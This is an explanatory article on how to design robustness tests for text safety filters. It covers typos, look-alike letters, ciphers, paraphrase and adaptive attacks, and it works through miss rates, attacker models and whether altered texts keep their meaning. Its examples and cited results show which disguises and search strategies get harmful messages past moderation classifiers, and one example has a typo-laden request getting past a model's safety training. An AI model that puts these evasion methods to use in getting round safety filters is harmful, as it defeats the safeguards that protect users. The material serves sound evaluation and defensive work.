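# Choosing input perturbations for robustness tests of text safety filters

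## What a perturbation test of a safety filter measures

A text safety filter, also called a guardrail model or moderation classifier, is a classifier that scores text for harmful content and flags anything that scores above a threshold. Companies use these filters to check what users send to language models and what the models write back, and online platforms use them to check posts and comments. A perturbation test takes texts whose correct verdict the tester knows, alters them in a way meant to preserve their meaning, and checks whether the filter still classifies them correctly. The alteration, such as a typo, a look-alike letter or a rewording, is called the perturbation, and the original text is called the clean text.

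Two tests of "robustness to typos" can measure quite different things. Much of the difference comes from how a filter turns text into a verdict.

### From text to verdict

Many current filters are language models trained further for this job. They typically receive a written content policy along with the text, and they can screen both the user's input and the output of the model they protect. Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, tested fifteen models as filters. Other filters are far smaller. The Bangla filter in *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), for example, is a simple statistical classifier trained on 1,664 prompts. Both kinds of filter convert the text to numbers, compute a score from them, and compare that score with a threshold.

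In a language model the first step is to cut the text into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has an identifying number, and each number points to a list of values from which the model calculates. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), which describes a platform for running such filters, gives the last step as a formula. The first token of the model's answer is either "safe" or "unsafe", and the model computes a raw value for each, here s and u. The score is then

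p(unsafe) = exp(u) / (exp(u) + exp(s))

and the filter flags the text if this score reaches the threshold. Only the gap between u and s counts. If u is larger by 1, the score is 0.73. If a small change to the text pushes u to half a point below s, the score is 0.38, and with a threshold of 0.5 the verdict has flipped.

Commercial filters return similar output. According to OpenAI's *Moderation* guide, the company's filter gives each of thirteen harm categories a score from 0 to 1 and a yes-or-no flag. In the guide's example, a frame from a war film, violence scores 0.86 and is flagged, while graphic violence scores 0.38 and is not. The guide also warns that policies based on the raw scores may need recalibration when the underlying model changes.

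Users of the same filter can reasonably choose different thresholds. *BanglaVeilGuard* uses a threshold of 0.43 in its research setting, chosen to balance misses against false alarms, and has a second setting of 0.35 for operators who want to catch more harmful prompts. It refuses a prompt scoring 0.40 only at the lower setting. A score of 0.9 also doesn't necessarily mean a 90% chance of harm. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that some of the filters that were best at separating harmful from harmless text gave unreliable confidence values, including more than 90% confidence in wrong verdicts.

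Suppose a test set holds 200 harmful and 800 harmless texts. On the clean texts, a filter flags 180 of the harmful ones and 40 of the harmless ones. Its miss rate, the share of harmful texts it fails to flag, is 20 out of 200, or 10%. Its false alarm rate, the share of harmless texts it flags, is 40 out of 800, or 5%. The tester then puts a typo in every text, and the filter misses 50 harmful texts and flags 64 harmless ones. The miss rate rises to 25% and the false alarm rate to 8%. Accuracy falls only from 94% to 88.6%, because most of the texts are harmless, so a tester who looked at accuracy alone would not see that two and a half times as many harmful texts now get through.

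A test needs to measure both the miss rate and the false positive rate. A filter that flagged every misspelled text would have a miss rate of zero under typos, but it would be useless to people who often misspell words. To check for this kind of problem, Bassani and Sanchez tested 100 harmless prompts alongside their 100 harmful ones, and one family of filters showed it.

### Why one letter can move the score

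Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, build their vocabulary from a large body of text. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) compares most of them to compression software, because they give a common word its own token and split rarer words into pieces. A misspelling is usually a rare word. Llama 3.2's tokenizer keeps "doctor" as one token but splits "doctro" into three ("do", "ct" and "ro"), while GPT-4o's splits "doctro" into two ("doct" and "ro"). *From Tokens to Words* (2024) gives the example of "development", which is normally a single token. Swapping two letters turns it into "de", "vel", "p" and "oment". Inserting an "f" in the middle turns it into "dev", "elf", "op" and "ment", which includes the unrelated word "elf".

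A person repairs such a word without noticing. The model has to calculate from a run of pieces that seldom stood together in its training text. Often the surrounding words are enough to recover the sense, but the score has still moved, and for a text near the threshold a small move will do. The effect should be largest when the damaged word was the one that gave the text away. (Very common misspellings may do less harm. As Altıntaş and colleagues point out, a tokenizer that met "teh" often enough in its own training data may well have a token for it.)

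Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured how many tokens each edit changed across five families of tokenizer. At a noise rate of 10%, one altered character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while one deleted word changed 1.0 to 1.7. They also tested nine models that turn sentences into vectors for comparing meanings. These kept 87 to 89% of their clean performance when a tenth of the words were missing, but only 51 to 63% when a tenth of the characters were replaced at random. The second comparison somewhat exaggerates the relative harm of character noise, because changing a tenth of the characters affects about four in ten five-letter words. The counts per edit are therefore the better guide.

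The nine models behaved almost identically under word deletion but differed more under character noise. The differences under character noise were roughly half as large among models that shared a tokenizer. A tester therefore can't reliably predict how one filter will handle typos from another filter's results.

Broken tokens do not explain every failure, though. Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in an easy question about the number of days in a week, and six of their fourteen models got it wrong, even though both words are ordinary single tokens. Tao and colleagues found that a word edit shifted a model's internal representation about three times as far as a character edit that disturbed the tokens equally. Character noise also hurt a model that works character by character and so has no tokens to break. It kept 70% of its clean performance, while three comparable models with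 ordinary tokenizers kept 49 to 55%.

### The families of change

*perturber* (Tran, 2026) lists 68 perturbations in eleven families for testing language models in general. Some apply to data formats that a safety filter would rarely receive. The grouping below is coarser and adds ciphers and indirect wording, both of which Bassani and Sanchez used on filters. The clean text is "The library closes at noon".

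| Family | What changes | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding and invisible characters | Another code for the same letter, or a character with no visible form, such as a zero-width space | The ｌｉｂｒａｒｙ closes at noon |
| Look-alikes | A homoglyph (a character that looks like another but has a different code), or a similar digit | The librаry closes at noon (with a Cyrillic "а"); The l1brary closes at n00n |
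| Typos | Missing, extra, neighbouring or swapped letters | The libary clsoes at noon |
| Spacing and case | Gaps inside words, missing gaps between them, capitals | The l i b r a r y CLOSES at noon |
| Word substitution | A synonym or a regional spelling | The library shuts at noon |
| Paraphrase | Wording and sentence structure together | Noon is closing time at the library |
| Ciphers | Every letter, by a fixed rule (here, 13 places along the alphabet) | Gur yvoenel pybfrf ng abba |
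| Indirect wording | Euphemism, metaphor or hint in place of the plain statement | The borrowed books get some peace after midday |

How odd a change looks to a person doesn't reliably predict how much it affects a model. Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models that differed only in their tokenizers, then asked them easy quiz questions in altered form. On the English questions, homoglyphs reduced accuracy by an average of 11% relative to the unaltered questions, ordinary typos by 15%, and putting everything in lower case by 7%. Full-width letters, which anyone can read, reduced it by 57%, although the one model whose tokenizer converts them back to standard letters lost only 7%. Putting a space between all the letters reduced it by 64%. These were small general-purpose models, not filters, so the ranking may not carry over, but the gaps are large enough to justify reporting each family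 of perturbations separately.

Word substitution and paraphrase work differently, by replacing ordinary words with other ordinary words. "Shuts" is about as ordinary a token as "closes", but a filter whose score depends on particular words will give a different score when those words are replaced. Indirect wording takes this furthest, because it may leave out the telling word altogether. A cipher removes every familiar token, and it is useful as a disguise only if the recipient, whether a person or a language model, can decode it.

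### Ordinary noise, known disguises and adaptive attack

The same swapped letter can appear in three tests that answer different questions, and published work does not always keep the names apart.

*PL-Guard* (2025), a safety benchmark for Polish, tests filters under ordinary noise. It makes between one and twenty alterations to each of 900 texts, using typing errors, text-scanning errors and wrong accents. The type and position of each alteration are random. A test like this estimates how often the filter errs on messy text, averaged over the places where the alterations could occur. *PL-Guard* calls the altered set "adversarial", although the alterations don't target the filter.

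A different kind of test uses a fixed list of deliberate disguises. The tester lists in advance the changes people might make to get past moderation, then applies the same list to every filter. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026) does this with changes to the form of Chinese characters. Accuracy fell by an average of 6.1 percentage points across twelve models, and the average drop stayed between 5.6 and 6.9 points whichever model was left out. Bassani and Sanchez also run this kind of test, even where they use plain typos like those of a careless typist, because they choose where the typos go. They use software to pick out the keywords of each prompt and put one typo in each keyword.

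The effect of a typo depends heavily on where it is placed. *Adv-BERT* (2020) tested a language model of that period on judging whether film reviews were positive, so the numbers are old and do not come from a safety filter, but the test isolates the effect of placement by using the same amount of noise each time. Accuracy was 92.9% on clean text and 86.1% with one typo in a random place. It was 91.7% when the typo was in the word to which the output was least sensitive, and 69.0% when it was in the word to which the output was most sensitive.

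*Adv-BERT* chose that word by looking inside the model, which is already a step towards worst-case search. An adaptive attacker tries a change, looks at the filter's answer or its internals, and tries again. The test then checks whether any version can get through within a set number of attempts, however rare such versions are. If the search finds none, one may still exist. In the *Adv-BERT* runs with seven or more typos, random placement did more damage than targeted placement, so the targeting was only a rough way of finding the worst case. The changes a search finds are also specific to one filter. Tao and colleagues note that changes crafted against one model behave differently on others by design.

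The worst-of-k miss rate falls between a fixed-list score and an adaptive search, and people easily mistake it for either. It uses a fixed list of k perturbations, tries each one on every harmful text, and counts a text as missed if any of them gets it through. One of the filters that Bassani and Sanchez tested missed 14 of 100 harmful prompts in clean form. Under five typo settings, taken one at a time, it missed between 16 and 34. If a prompt counts as missed whenever at least one of the five settings gets it through, the figure is 48. Someone could quote 48 or any of the five separate figures as the filter's miss rate under typos. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) scores paraphrases similarly, counting a text as flipped if at least one rewording changes its label. Such rates can only go up as the list gets longer, so they mean little without k. They also fall short of a true worst case, since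 nobody revised the list after seeing the filter's answers.

A corruption suite is a fixed, published list of perturbations, usually graded by strength and applied to a whole test set. The format came to text from image recognition, where it was established by ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with blur, noise and weather effects added at graded strengths. Research on noisy text is older. Tao and colleagues cite Belinkov and Bisk, who showed in 2018 that typos and scrambled letters lowered translation systems' scores on a standard quality measure by tens of points.

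A test suite can include any change that somebody can program, so it is easy to fill one with failures that reveal very little. Bassani and Sanchez also put their prompts into Morse code, and fourteen of the fifteen filters then flagged either nearly everything or nearly nothing, harmful and harmless alike. A miss rate of 100% here mostly shows that the filter cannot read Morse code. Whether that matters depends on who would send such a text, whether the model behind the filter could decode it, and whether some earlier step in the system would have decoded it first. The answers are quite different for a harmful prompt that gets through because of one swapped letter, yet both failures count the same in a miss rate. Anyone who builds or judges such a test therefore needs to know which changes make a failure informative.

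## Deciding whose text changes the test stands for

A 25% miss rate under typos could mean that a quarter of harmful messages get through when people type carelessly. It could also mean that anyone who deliberately misspells a harmful message has a one-in-four chance of getting it through, or only that the filter depends heavily on exact spelling. A test designed to support one of these claims is usually weak evidence for the others. Before choosing perturbations, the tester should therefore write down the claim in a few sentences, specifying who alters the text, what they plausibly do to it, which system receives it, and which score would show whether the claim is true.

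The tester also has to decide which altered texts to count. *CRYPTEXT* (2023), which describes a database of altered spellings from social media, distinguishes perturbations from adversarial texts. Both keep the meaning, but an adversarial text must also fool a particular model. To measure a filter's miss rate, the tester has to count all perturbations, including those the filter handles correctly, because a set of only the texts that fooled the filter would always give a miss rate of 100%.

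### Does every change need a sender?

The case for naming a sender comes mostly from research on images. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) reviewed well over fifty papers on defending classifiers against altered inputs. Nearly all assumed that the attacker receives a randomly chosen image, may change its pixels by a tiny amount, and wins if the classifier's answer changes. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep their changes invisible, and they couldn't find a convincing one. For example, someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, and people who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing crop the picture or film a television screen because their viewers will put up with a worse picture.

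They conclude that a limit on the size of a change has little to do with security unless a realistic attacker would keep to it. This counts against a text suite that claims to measure security but allows, say, at most two altered characters per message, because a person dodging moderation can alter twenty, as long as readers still understand. One of the paper's examples of well-motivated work is a spam filter that Sculley, Wachman and Brodley built to cope with senders who misspelt the words typical of spam. The filter still made errors, but it addressed a tactic that spammers commonly used at the time.

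Gilmer and colleagues also distinguish attackers who must get one particular item through from attackers who only need something of the right kind. Someone pirating a boxing match has to stream that match, but a spammer can write a new advertisement from scratch. A perturbation test always starts from a given text, so it only covers senders who need to get a particular message through.

The same paper contains part of a good reply to the demand for a realistic attacker. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, notes that research on tiny changes can be useful basic research if it exposes shortcomings in the models. The paper also grants in its conclusion that errors found through an artificial search are still errors, and worth removing if possible.

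*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) uses both kinds of change to test reward models, which score a language model's answers and which developers use in training. Some changes imitate a real source of noise: neighbouring-key errors for typing, conversion to speech and back for voice input, and homoglyphs for scanned text. Others are artificial, such as adding ten quotation marks on either side of the text. Hardly anyone would send that, but the meaning survives, so if the model switches to preferring the worse of two answers, the fault is in the model.

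Wu and colleagues also found that weaknesses to different changes can be related. When they trained a reward model to give similar scores to paraphrases, its average accuracy loss under all the other changes fell from 15.9 to 8.3 percentage points on ordinary chat questions. This makes it more plausible that a failure under an artificial change points to a problem real users will also run into.

The results on the safety questions in the same experiment were less encouraging. The training reduced the overall loss from 9.2 points to 5.8, so the model became more robust by the usual measure. But its accuracy fell on both unaltered questions (from 84.6% to 78.9%) and altered ones (from 75.3% to 73.1%). Gilmer and colleagues warn about this kind of trade, and say that anyone who raises a model's ordinary error rate should assume that the system has become less secure.

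Artificial changes are therefore useful in a test as long as the claim is about the model. They can show that a filter's verdicts depend on spacing around punctuation, even if nobody would send text spaced that way. But a claim that users will get harmful messages through 20% of the time has to be tested with changes that users would actually make.

### An ordinary user who mistypes

Ordinary users hit the wrong key, leave out letters, forget punctuation and put capitals in the wrong place. They also phrase the same request in different ways. They aren't trying to evade the filter, so the test should place errors at random or follow the pattern of real typing.

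Data on how often this happens in messages to language models is thin. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, cite a 2024 paper by Wang and colleagues for the figure that over 40% of real user inputs contain typos or grammatical errors. Even if that is right, it implies quite light noise. Suppose messages average 20 words and errors fall independently. If 40% of messages contain at least one error, the error rate per word is

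1 − 0.6^(1/20) ≈ 0.025

or about one word in forty. *reWordBench* alters between 30% and 50% of words in its typo settings, which is twelve to twenty times as much. A tester who wants to make a claim about ordinary users should count the errors in a sample of the service's own traffic and set the severity from that.

In *Latent Undertow*, David and colleagues used a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal values, to detect malicious prompts. They trained it on text from 29 public datasets, then altered the test messages with up to five ordinary typing slips each: a question mark typed as a full stop, a wrong key in the last word, another wrong key a few words earlier, a capital letter too soon, and a full stop added or dropped. These slips changed an average of 3.3 characters per message and raised the probe's miss rate from 2.6% to 14.6% at a false alarm rate of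 1%.

Most of these slips were close to the end of the message, and this probe reads the model's state at the very end. When David and colleagues instead put a typo in every second word, which damages the text far more, the probe lost 6.9 percentage points of detection rather than 12.0. Another probe, which averaged over the last 16 tokens, lost only 0.9 points under the original slips. David and colleagues describe their set of slips as a stress test and don't claim that it matches any measured pattern of typing. The 12-point loss is good evidence of a weakness in the first probe, but weak evidence of how many malicious prompts an average user's typing would hide.

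They also trained probes with one whole dataset left out, then tested them on that dataset without adding typos. The chance that a malicious message scored above a harmless one fell from 99.8% to between 81% and 92%. Typos had lowered it by about half a percentage point. If the claim concerns ordinary users, unaltered messages from an unfamiliar source may well deserve more of the testing effort than typos.

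For this sender the right scores are the average miss rate and the average false alarm rate at a realistic severity. The false alarm rate affects more people, because most users are sending harmless messages. A score that counts the worst of several versions would be wrong here, since an ordinary user normally sends only one. This affects how to read the paraphrase results in *Guarding the Meaning*. Across six filters, rewording flipped between 36% and 75% of the verdicts that had been confidently "unsafe", and fewer than 1% of those that had been confidently "safe". The imbalance is worrying. But these are worst-of-several figures, so a person who phrases a request once would meet a flip less often. (Values such as 50.00% and 75.00% also suggest that some filters rated few texts confidently unsafe.)

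### A user who disguises words

People who want to get a word past moderation respell it in ways readers still recognise. Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, collected such spellings from over 18 million sentences in nine datasets, mostly of social media posts and comments. They gave each word a code for its sound, treated similar-looking characters as the same letter, and grouped words that shared a code and differed by only a few characters. This produced more than 600,000 variant spellings. People repeat letters, insert hyphens, swap in similar-sounding letters, and use capitals to highlight a second word, as in "repubLIEcan".

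Le and colleagues then took three programs that researchers use to alter words, generated every variant the programs could make of certain offensive words, and checked how many appeared in real comments.

| Source of the variants | Kind of change | Found on Reddit | Found in news comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | Imitation typos and similar edits | 51.6% (126 of 244) | 7.1% |
| VIPER | Accented letters | 3.2% (1 of 31) | 0.13% |
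| DeepWordBug | Look-alike letters | 0% (0 of 31) | 0.27% |
| Le and colleagues' collection | Spellings from human writing | 82.4% (266 of 323) | 55.7% |

The Reddit column covers only five words and counts a variant if at least 50 commenters used it. The news column covers over 3,000 words and counts any appearance in 34 million comments. The collection of human spellings was bound to do better than the programs. The programs' low figures are more informative, because a suite of random accents and look-alike letters would mostly contain spellings that these commenters never used. Anyone could still produce such spellings by pasting text into a converter, but the tester would need some other reason to include them.

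Ye, Le and Lee (2023), in *NoisyHate*, turned the human spellings into a test set. They took toxic comments from a public dataset, used a classifier to find the word that mattered most in each, and replaced it with a variant that people had written. The variants fall into five types: repeated letters, missing letters, special characters, mixed capitals, and capitals that spell a second word. Crowd workers checked the 2,120 altered sentences, and 1,339 remained. At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective API, a toxicity scorer from Google and its sister company Jigsaw, caught 81.4% of the comments in clean form and 67.2% in altered form. A BERT classifier, the second best on the altered comments, caught 55.7% of them.

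*NoisyHate* contains only toxic comments, so it can't be used to measure false alarms. This is a serious gap, because people also change spellings for innocent reasons. Ye and colleagues' instructions to crowd workers give catching the eye and making jokes as reasons, along with avoiding filters, and Le and colleagues' collection includes variants of harmless words, such as "Hi-Larious". Anyone using *NoisyHate* should also apply the same five types of change to harmless comments.

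Neither corpus shows how often people disguise words. Le and colleagues counted distinct spellings, so a variant used once counts as much as one used a million times, and Ye and colleagues deliberately sampled more of the rare types. The missing number can decide which filter to buy. Suppose filter A misses 10% of plain harmful messages and 40% of disguised ones, while filter B misses 13% and 25%. If d is the share of harmful messages that are disguised, B misses fewer overall only when

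15d > 3(1 − d)

that is, when d is more than one in six. Goodfellow makes the same point in the paper with Gilmer, using an image classifier whose defence was worth having only if attackers of the tested kind were present at least 7.1% of the time. Without an estimate of d, the tester should report plain and disguised messages separately, and each disguise separately too. A single average would mainly reflect the mix that the tester happened to choose.

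Lists of disguises also go out of date. Ye and colleagues reran four altered sentences that had once evaded Perspective API. The original papers reported toxicity scores between 0.07 and 0.27, but by 2022 the scores were between 0.55 and 0.88. Four sentences are weak evidence, but the pattern is plausible because developers can collect examples of a known disguise and train filters on them. A claim about this sender should therefore give the date of the list used.

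### A determined attacker with many tries

Someone who keeps trying until a message gets through might use any change that leaves the message usable, however rare that change is in everyday writing, and the number of attempts matters a great deal. Le and colleagues tested Perspective API on 200 toxic comments. When they replaced words at random with human-written variants, its score fell from 0.95 to 0.90 with a quarter of the words altered and to 0.82 with half. When a search program chose the variants, drawing on TextBugger's as well, the score fell to 0.12. They call the score precision, but since all the comments were toxic, it appears to be the share still flagged. Much of the difference comes from the searching, because both tests used mostly the same variants.

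An attacker who can also choose the message may not need to alter it. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker sends unaltered examples until the classifier gets one wrong. The filter in Bassani and Sanchez's study missed 14 of 100 clean prompts, so an attacker who sent ten of those prompts at random would get at least one past it almost 80% of the time. A low miss rate under perturbation gives little protection against this attacker if the clean miss rate is high.

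The score for this sender is the share of harmful texts for which at least one attempt succeeds, reported with the number of attempts allowed. An adaptive search estimates this share better than a worst-of-k rate does. Gilmer and colleagues suggest checking such searches by comparing attackers of different strengths. If a filter appears more robust against a more capable attacker than against a weaker one, the search was incomplete, because the more capable attacker could have copied the weaker one. One example is the *Adv-BERT* runs in which random typos did more damage than targeted ones.

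The number of attempts in the test, k, should be based on how many the service allows an attacker. A platform that suspends an account after the first flagged message allows far fewer than a public interface that returns a score every time.

### The filter alone or the whole pipeline

A tester can send altered text straight to the filter or through the whole pipeline, which includes everything that runs before and after the filter in deployment. Testing the filter alone makes sense for comparing products or finding out what to retrain. A claim about what text users can get through has to take account of the pipeline.

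The clearest measurement of what goes wrong otherwise comes from particle physics and uses sensor data rather than text. In *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026) studied a neural network that helps operators align crystals in CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The crystals steer stray particles into an absorber, and the network classifies short stretches of signal from two radiation sensors. Before a stretch reaches the network, software rescales each sensor's values to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then fills any unused space with zeros.

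Fink and colleagues used standard attack software to search for small disturbances that changed the network's answer on 296 test stretches. One software package found no such disturbance for 83.8% of the stretches when the attack accounted for all the preprocessing, but for only 71.6% when it left out the zero-filling. When the researchers ran the disturbances found without the zero-filling through the real preprocessing, most stopped working, and the figure rose to 91.9%. Across the set-ups that left out one preprocessing step, robustness appeared 9 to 23 percentage points lower before this check than after it. With a cruder model of sensor noise and no preprocessing, a second package gave a figure of 9.5%, compared with 79.4% for the full analysis.

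The attack that ignored the zero-filling reported failures on 28% of the stretches, but most of those failures could never happen in use. It also missed real failures, since the 8% that survived the check were only half of the 16% that the full analysis found. Changing one value after the rescaling step moves the mean away from 0, so no sensor reading could have produced that input.

The percentages won't carry over to text filters, but the mechanism can. If a deployed normaliser turns full-width letters into standard ones, a tester who feeds full-width letters directly to the filter is testing inputs that the filter never receives. (Whether such changes should stay in the suite is a separate question.)

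In text, the pipeline can also make a filter less reliable. Many chat services retrieve documents related to a question and add them to the prompt. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) measured what happens when the filter reads those documents too. With five harmless documents attached, filters changed their verdict on about 14% of harmless questions, and at a similar rate on harmful ones. The harmless text pushed verdicts towards "safe", which reduced false alarms but made filters miss harmful questions. A test that uses only the questions would not detect this, so leaving out the pipeline can make a filter look more robust than it is.

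The language model behind the filter also reacts to altered text. In *Can Typos Cause Harm?*, Zinjad, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026) put typos and paraphrases into harmful queries and found that some responses from several open models became less safe and others safer, with some unsafe answers turning into refusals. In an example from David and colleagues, a malicious request got past a model's safety training once every second word had a typo. An altered message that gets past the filter may therefore lead to a refusal, or to an answer that the clean version would not have received.

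For most purposes, it is best to test the filter with its real preprocessing and context in place, and to score the filter's own verdict. The tester can separately record whether the whole system produced a harmful answer. That result alone could hide a filter's weakness if the model happens to refuse, and it could change as soon as the company replaces the model.

### A claim written out

For Fernleaf, an invented homework-help chat service, the claim might read:

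> This test estimates how often Fernleaf's input filter gives the wrong verdict on English messages from careless typists and from users who disguise words. Careless typists make random errors in about one word in forty, the rate in a sample of Fernleaf's own messages. The test reports the average miss rate and false alarm rate for this group. Users who disguise words alter the word that matters most by repeating or dropping letters, inserting special characters or changing capitals. The test reports both rates separately for each disguise because Fernleaf doesn't know how common each one is. Every message passes through the live service's preprocessing and reaches the filter with the usual conversation history and retrieved pages. A message that the filter wrongly lets through counts as a miss even if the chat model then refuses to answer. The list of disguises dates from October 2026. The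 result does not cover people who write a new message from scratch or keep retrying until one gets through. Fernleaf will not launch with this filter if any disguise raises the miss rate by more than 10 percentage points or the false alarm rate by more than 2.

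## Checking that an altered text keeps its meaning and its label

Fernleaf's claim counts every harmful message that the filter lets through as a miss. This only makes sense if the message is still harmful after the tester alters it. If a perturbation turns an insult into an innocent remark, the filter is right to let it through, and the test wrongly records a failure. The test therefore depends on label preservation, the condition that harmful texts stay harmful and harmless ones stay harmless.

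Even a modest number of spoiled texts can distort the result. Suppose a share v of the altered texts is still harmful, and the filter misses a share m of these. Of the texts that have become harmless, it correctly lets through a share c. The measured miss rate is then

v × m + (1 − v) × c

With v = 0.8, m = 0.15 and c = 0.95, this comes to 0.12 + 0.19 = 0.31. A filter that misses 15% of harmful texts appears to miss 31%, and about six in ten of the recorded misses are correct verdicts. A worst-of-k miss rate is distorted even more, because a single spoiled version can be enough to count a text as missed. If each of five perturbations independently spoils 10% of texts, about 41% of texts (1 − 0.9^5) have at least one spoiled version.

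An alteration can also make a harmless text harmful. Changing one letter at random can turn "We should hug him" into "We should mug him", and a filter that flags the result hasn't raised a false alarm.

### Readable, usable and still forbidden

Whether an altered text is still harmful depends on whether a person can read it, whether the language model behind the filter can act on it, and whether the content policy still forbids it. Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold. Suppose Fernleaf's policy forbids insults, and the clean text is "Write a poem calling my brother dim".

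| Version | Can a person read it? | Can the model act on it? | Does the policy forbid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jevgr n cbrz pnyyvat zl oebgure qvz | Not at sight | Yes, if it can decode the cipher | Yes |
| The clean text with a space between all the letters | Yes | Perhaps not, if the model is small | Yes |
| Write a poem calling my brother faint | Yes | Yes | No |

Wu and colleagues tested reward models with the cipher in the first row, which shifts each letter 13 places. They cited earlier work which found that this cipher is common in training text and familiar to language models. They also tried a two-place shift to check whether a model was decoding the text or relying on a memorised pattern. Altıntaş and colleagues' small models did badly on text spaced out like the second row. In the last row, replacing "dim" with "faint" roughly keeps the meaning when the word describes a light,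 but not when it describes a brother.

Which kind of readability matters depends on whether the text is meant for people or a language model. On a forum where people read each other's posts, a message in cipher insults hardly anyone because few can read it, but the same message can still get a language model to write the requested poem. To check whether a model can interpret a perturbation, a tester can ask it to restate altered messages in plain words. Harmless messages of similar length are better for this check because the model may refuse to restate harmful ones.

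An edit can also preserve a text's meaning but change its correct label, or change the meaning but preserve the label. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a classifier that separates modern from early modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. Similarly, under a policy against swearing, replacing a swear word with a polite synonym keeps the meaning but removes the violation. By contrast, "Write a poem calling my cousin dim" has a new meaning but is just as much an insult. Edits used to measure a miss rate must preserve the label, while those used to show that someone can get a particular message through must preserve the meaning as well.

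An altered text doesn't have to look natural. Morris and colleagues treat looking unsuspicious as a separate requirement that applies only in some settings. Odd-looking texts should stay in the test unless the claim being tested involves human moderators who would notice them.

### Asking people

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 people about more than 3,000 short reviews of films and services. Nine programs had altered some of the reviews by replacing words until a classifier gave the wrong answer. Each participant labelled a mix of five altered and five unaltered reviews as positive or negative, without seeing two versions of the same review. Participants gave the original label to 71.9% of the altered reviews and 88.8% of the unaltered ones.

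The paper's main figure is that people put 28% of the altered texts in a different class. But they did the same with 11% of the unaltered texts, so the gap of 17 percentage points is a fairer estimate of the damage. The damage also varied a great deal between programs. People gave the original label to 55.4% of the texts altered by BAE and CLARE, which is close to guessing. For four other programs the share was between 84% and 88%, which did not differ significantly from the unaltered reviews. BAE and CLARE use a language model to suggest words that fit the surrounding sentence, and a word with the opposite meaning often fits just as well. "Word substitution" is therefore too broad a category to approve or reject as a whole.

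The alterations preserved the reviews' labels better than their meaning. Participants gave an average rating of 2.11 when asked whether an altered review preserved the original's meaning, on a scale from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes"). They also suspected computer involvement in 60% of the altered reviews, compared with 21% of the unaltered ones.

Morris and colleagues had found similar problems with two programs that swap words for synonyms, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. They picked 100 successful alterations for each pairing of program and dataset and collected ten ratings of each from crowd workers. The workers saw both versions and rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both well below the minimum of 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues propose. In one film review, TextFooler changed "hardly memorable"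 to "just memorable".

The wording of the question affects the answer. Morris and colleagues warn against asking how "similar" two sentences are, because people tend to call sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if one changed word reverses the meaning. Individual ratings are also noisy, and on average only about five of the ten workers chose the most popular of the five answers. For future surveys, Morris and colleagues suggest mixing in easy items with known answers and rejecting the work of people who get them wrong.

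These failure rates are probably higher than those in a typical filter test, because both studies looked only at altered texts that had fooled a classifier, and such texts are more likely to be spoiled. If a program accidentally turns a positive review into a negative one, a classifier that correctly calls it negative counts as fooled. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) gives an idea of how strong this effect is. When people altered the texts by hand, 58% of the alterations that fooled the classifier kept the original sentiment, compared with 90% of those that didn't fool it. For TextFooler, the figures were 93% and 100%.

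A fixed list of typos applied to every text should spoil a smaller share of texts than these programs did, but the spoiled texts will still be overrepresented among the filter's misses, for the same reason. In the calculation at the start of this section, they made up 20% of the altered texts but 61% of the misses. The measured miss rate can therefore be badly inflated even when a tester checks a few altered texts at random and finds that most kept their meaning and label.

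One response is to have people approve every item. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, built a robustness benchmark with 14 methods of altering text and had five annotators label each candidate. They kept an item only if at least four annotators chose the same label and that label matched the original. Only about 10% of the generated examples met this standard. Selection again partly explains the low figure, since Wang and colleagues had already discarded word-level alterations that caused errors in only one of their three models.

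Strict agreement rules remove texts that were ambiguous before anyone altered them. In a safety test, these texts often score near the filter's threshold, so a rule that removes most of them can make the filter look more robust than it is.

### Similarity scores and edit distance

Human checking is slow, so many tests use an automatic score instead. A common one comes from a sentence encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning. The cosine similarity of two such lists a and b is

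(a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

It equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction. The tester sets a cut-off and discards altered texts that score below it.

Wu and colleagues used a floor of 0.7 in *reWordBench*, but only for three of their perturbations: translating the text into Spanish and back, converting it to speech and back, and deleting a random word. If a result scored below 0.7, they generated another, and they left the item out after ten failed attempts. They acknowledge that their more natural perturbations, which include these three, may not preserve meaning perfectly. Such a floor catches a translation that has turned into nonsense, but it is much less likely to catch the loss of one small word, such as the "not" in "I would not hurt him".

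Morris and colleagues asked people to rate altered texts at several levels of similarity, and chose as their cut-off the level at which raters, on average, agreed that the meaning had survived. With their encoder this was 0.98. Cut-offs for different encoders aren't directly comparable, so this doesn't prove that 0.7 was too low for Wu and colleagues. Morris and colleagues also raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5, the value in TextFooler, to 0.9, and added a grammar checker. Average ratings for meaning rose to between 3.9 and 4.2, and the share of texts for which TextFooler could fool the classifier fell from 85–95% to 5–15%.

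Most of that fall came from the stricter limit on individual words. When Morris and colleagues removed it and kept the other checks, the success rate rose back to between 53% and 87%. Strict cut-offs also discard valid alterations, so the fall does not mean that nearly all the original successes were invalid.

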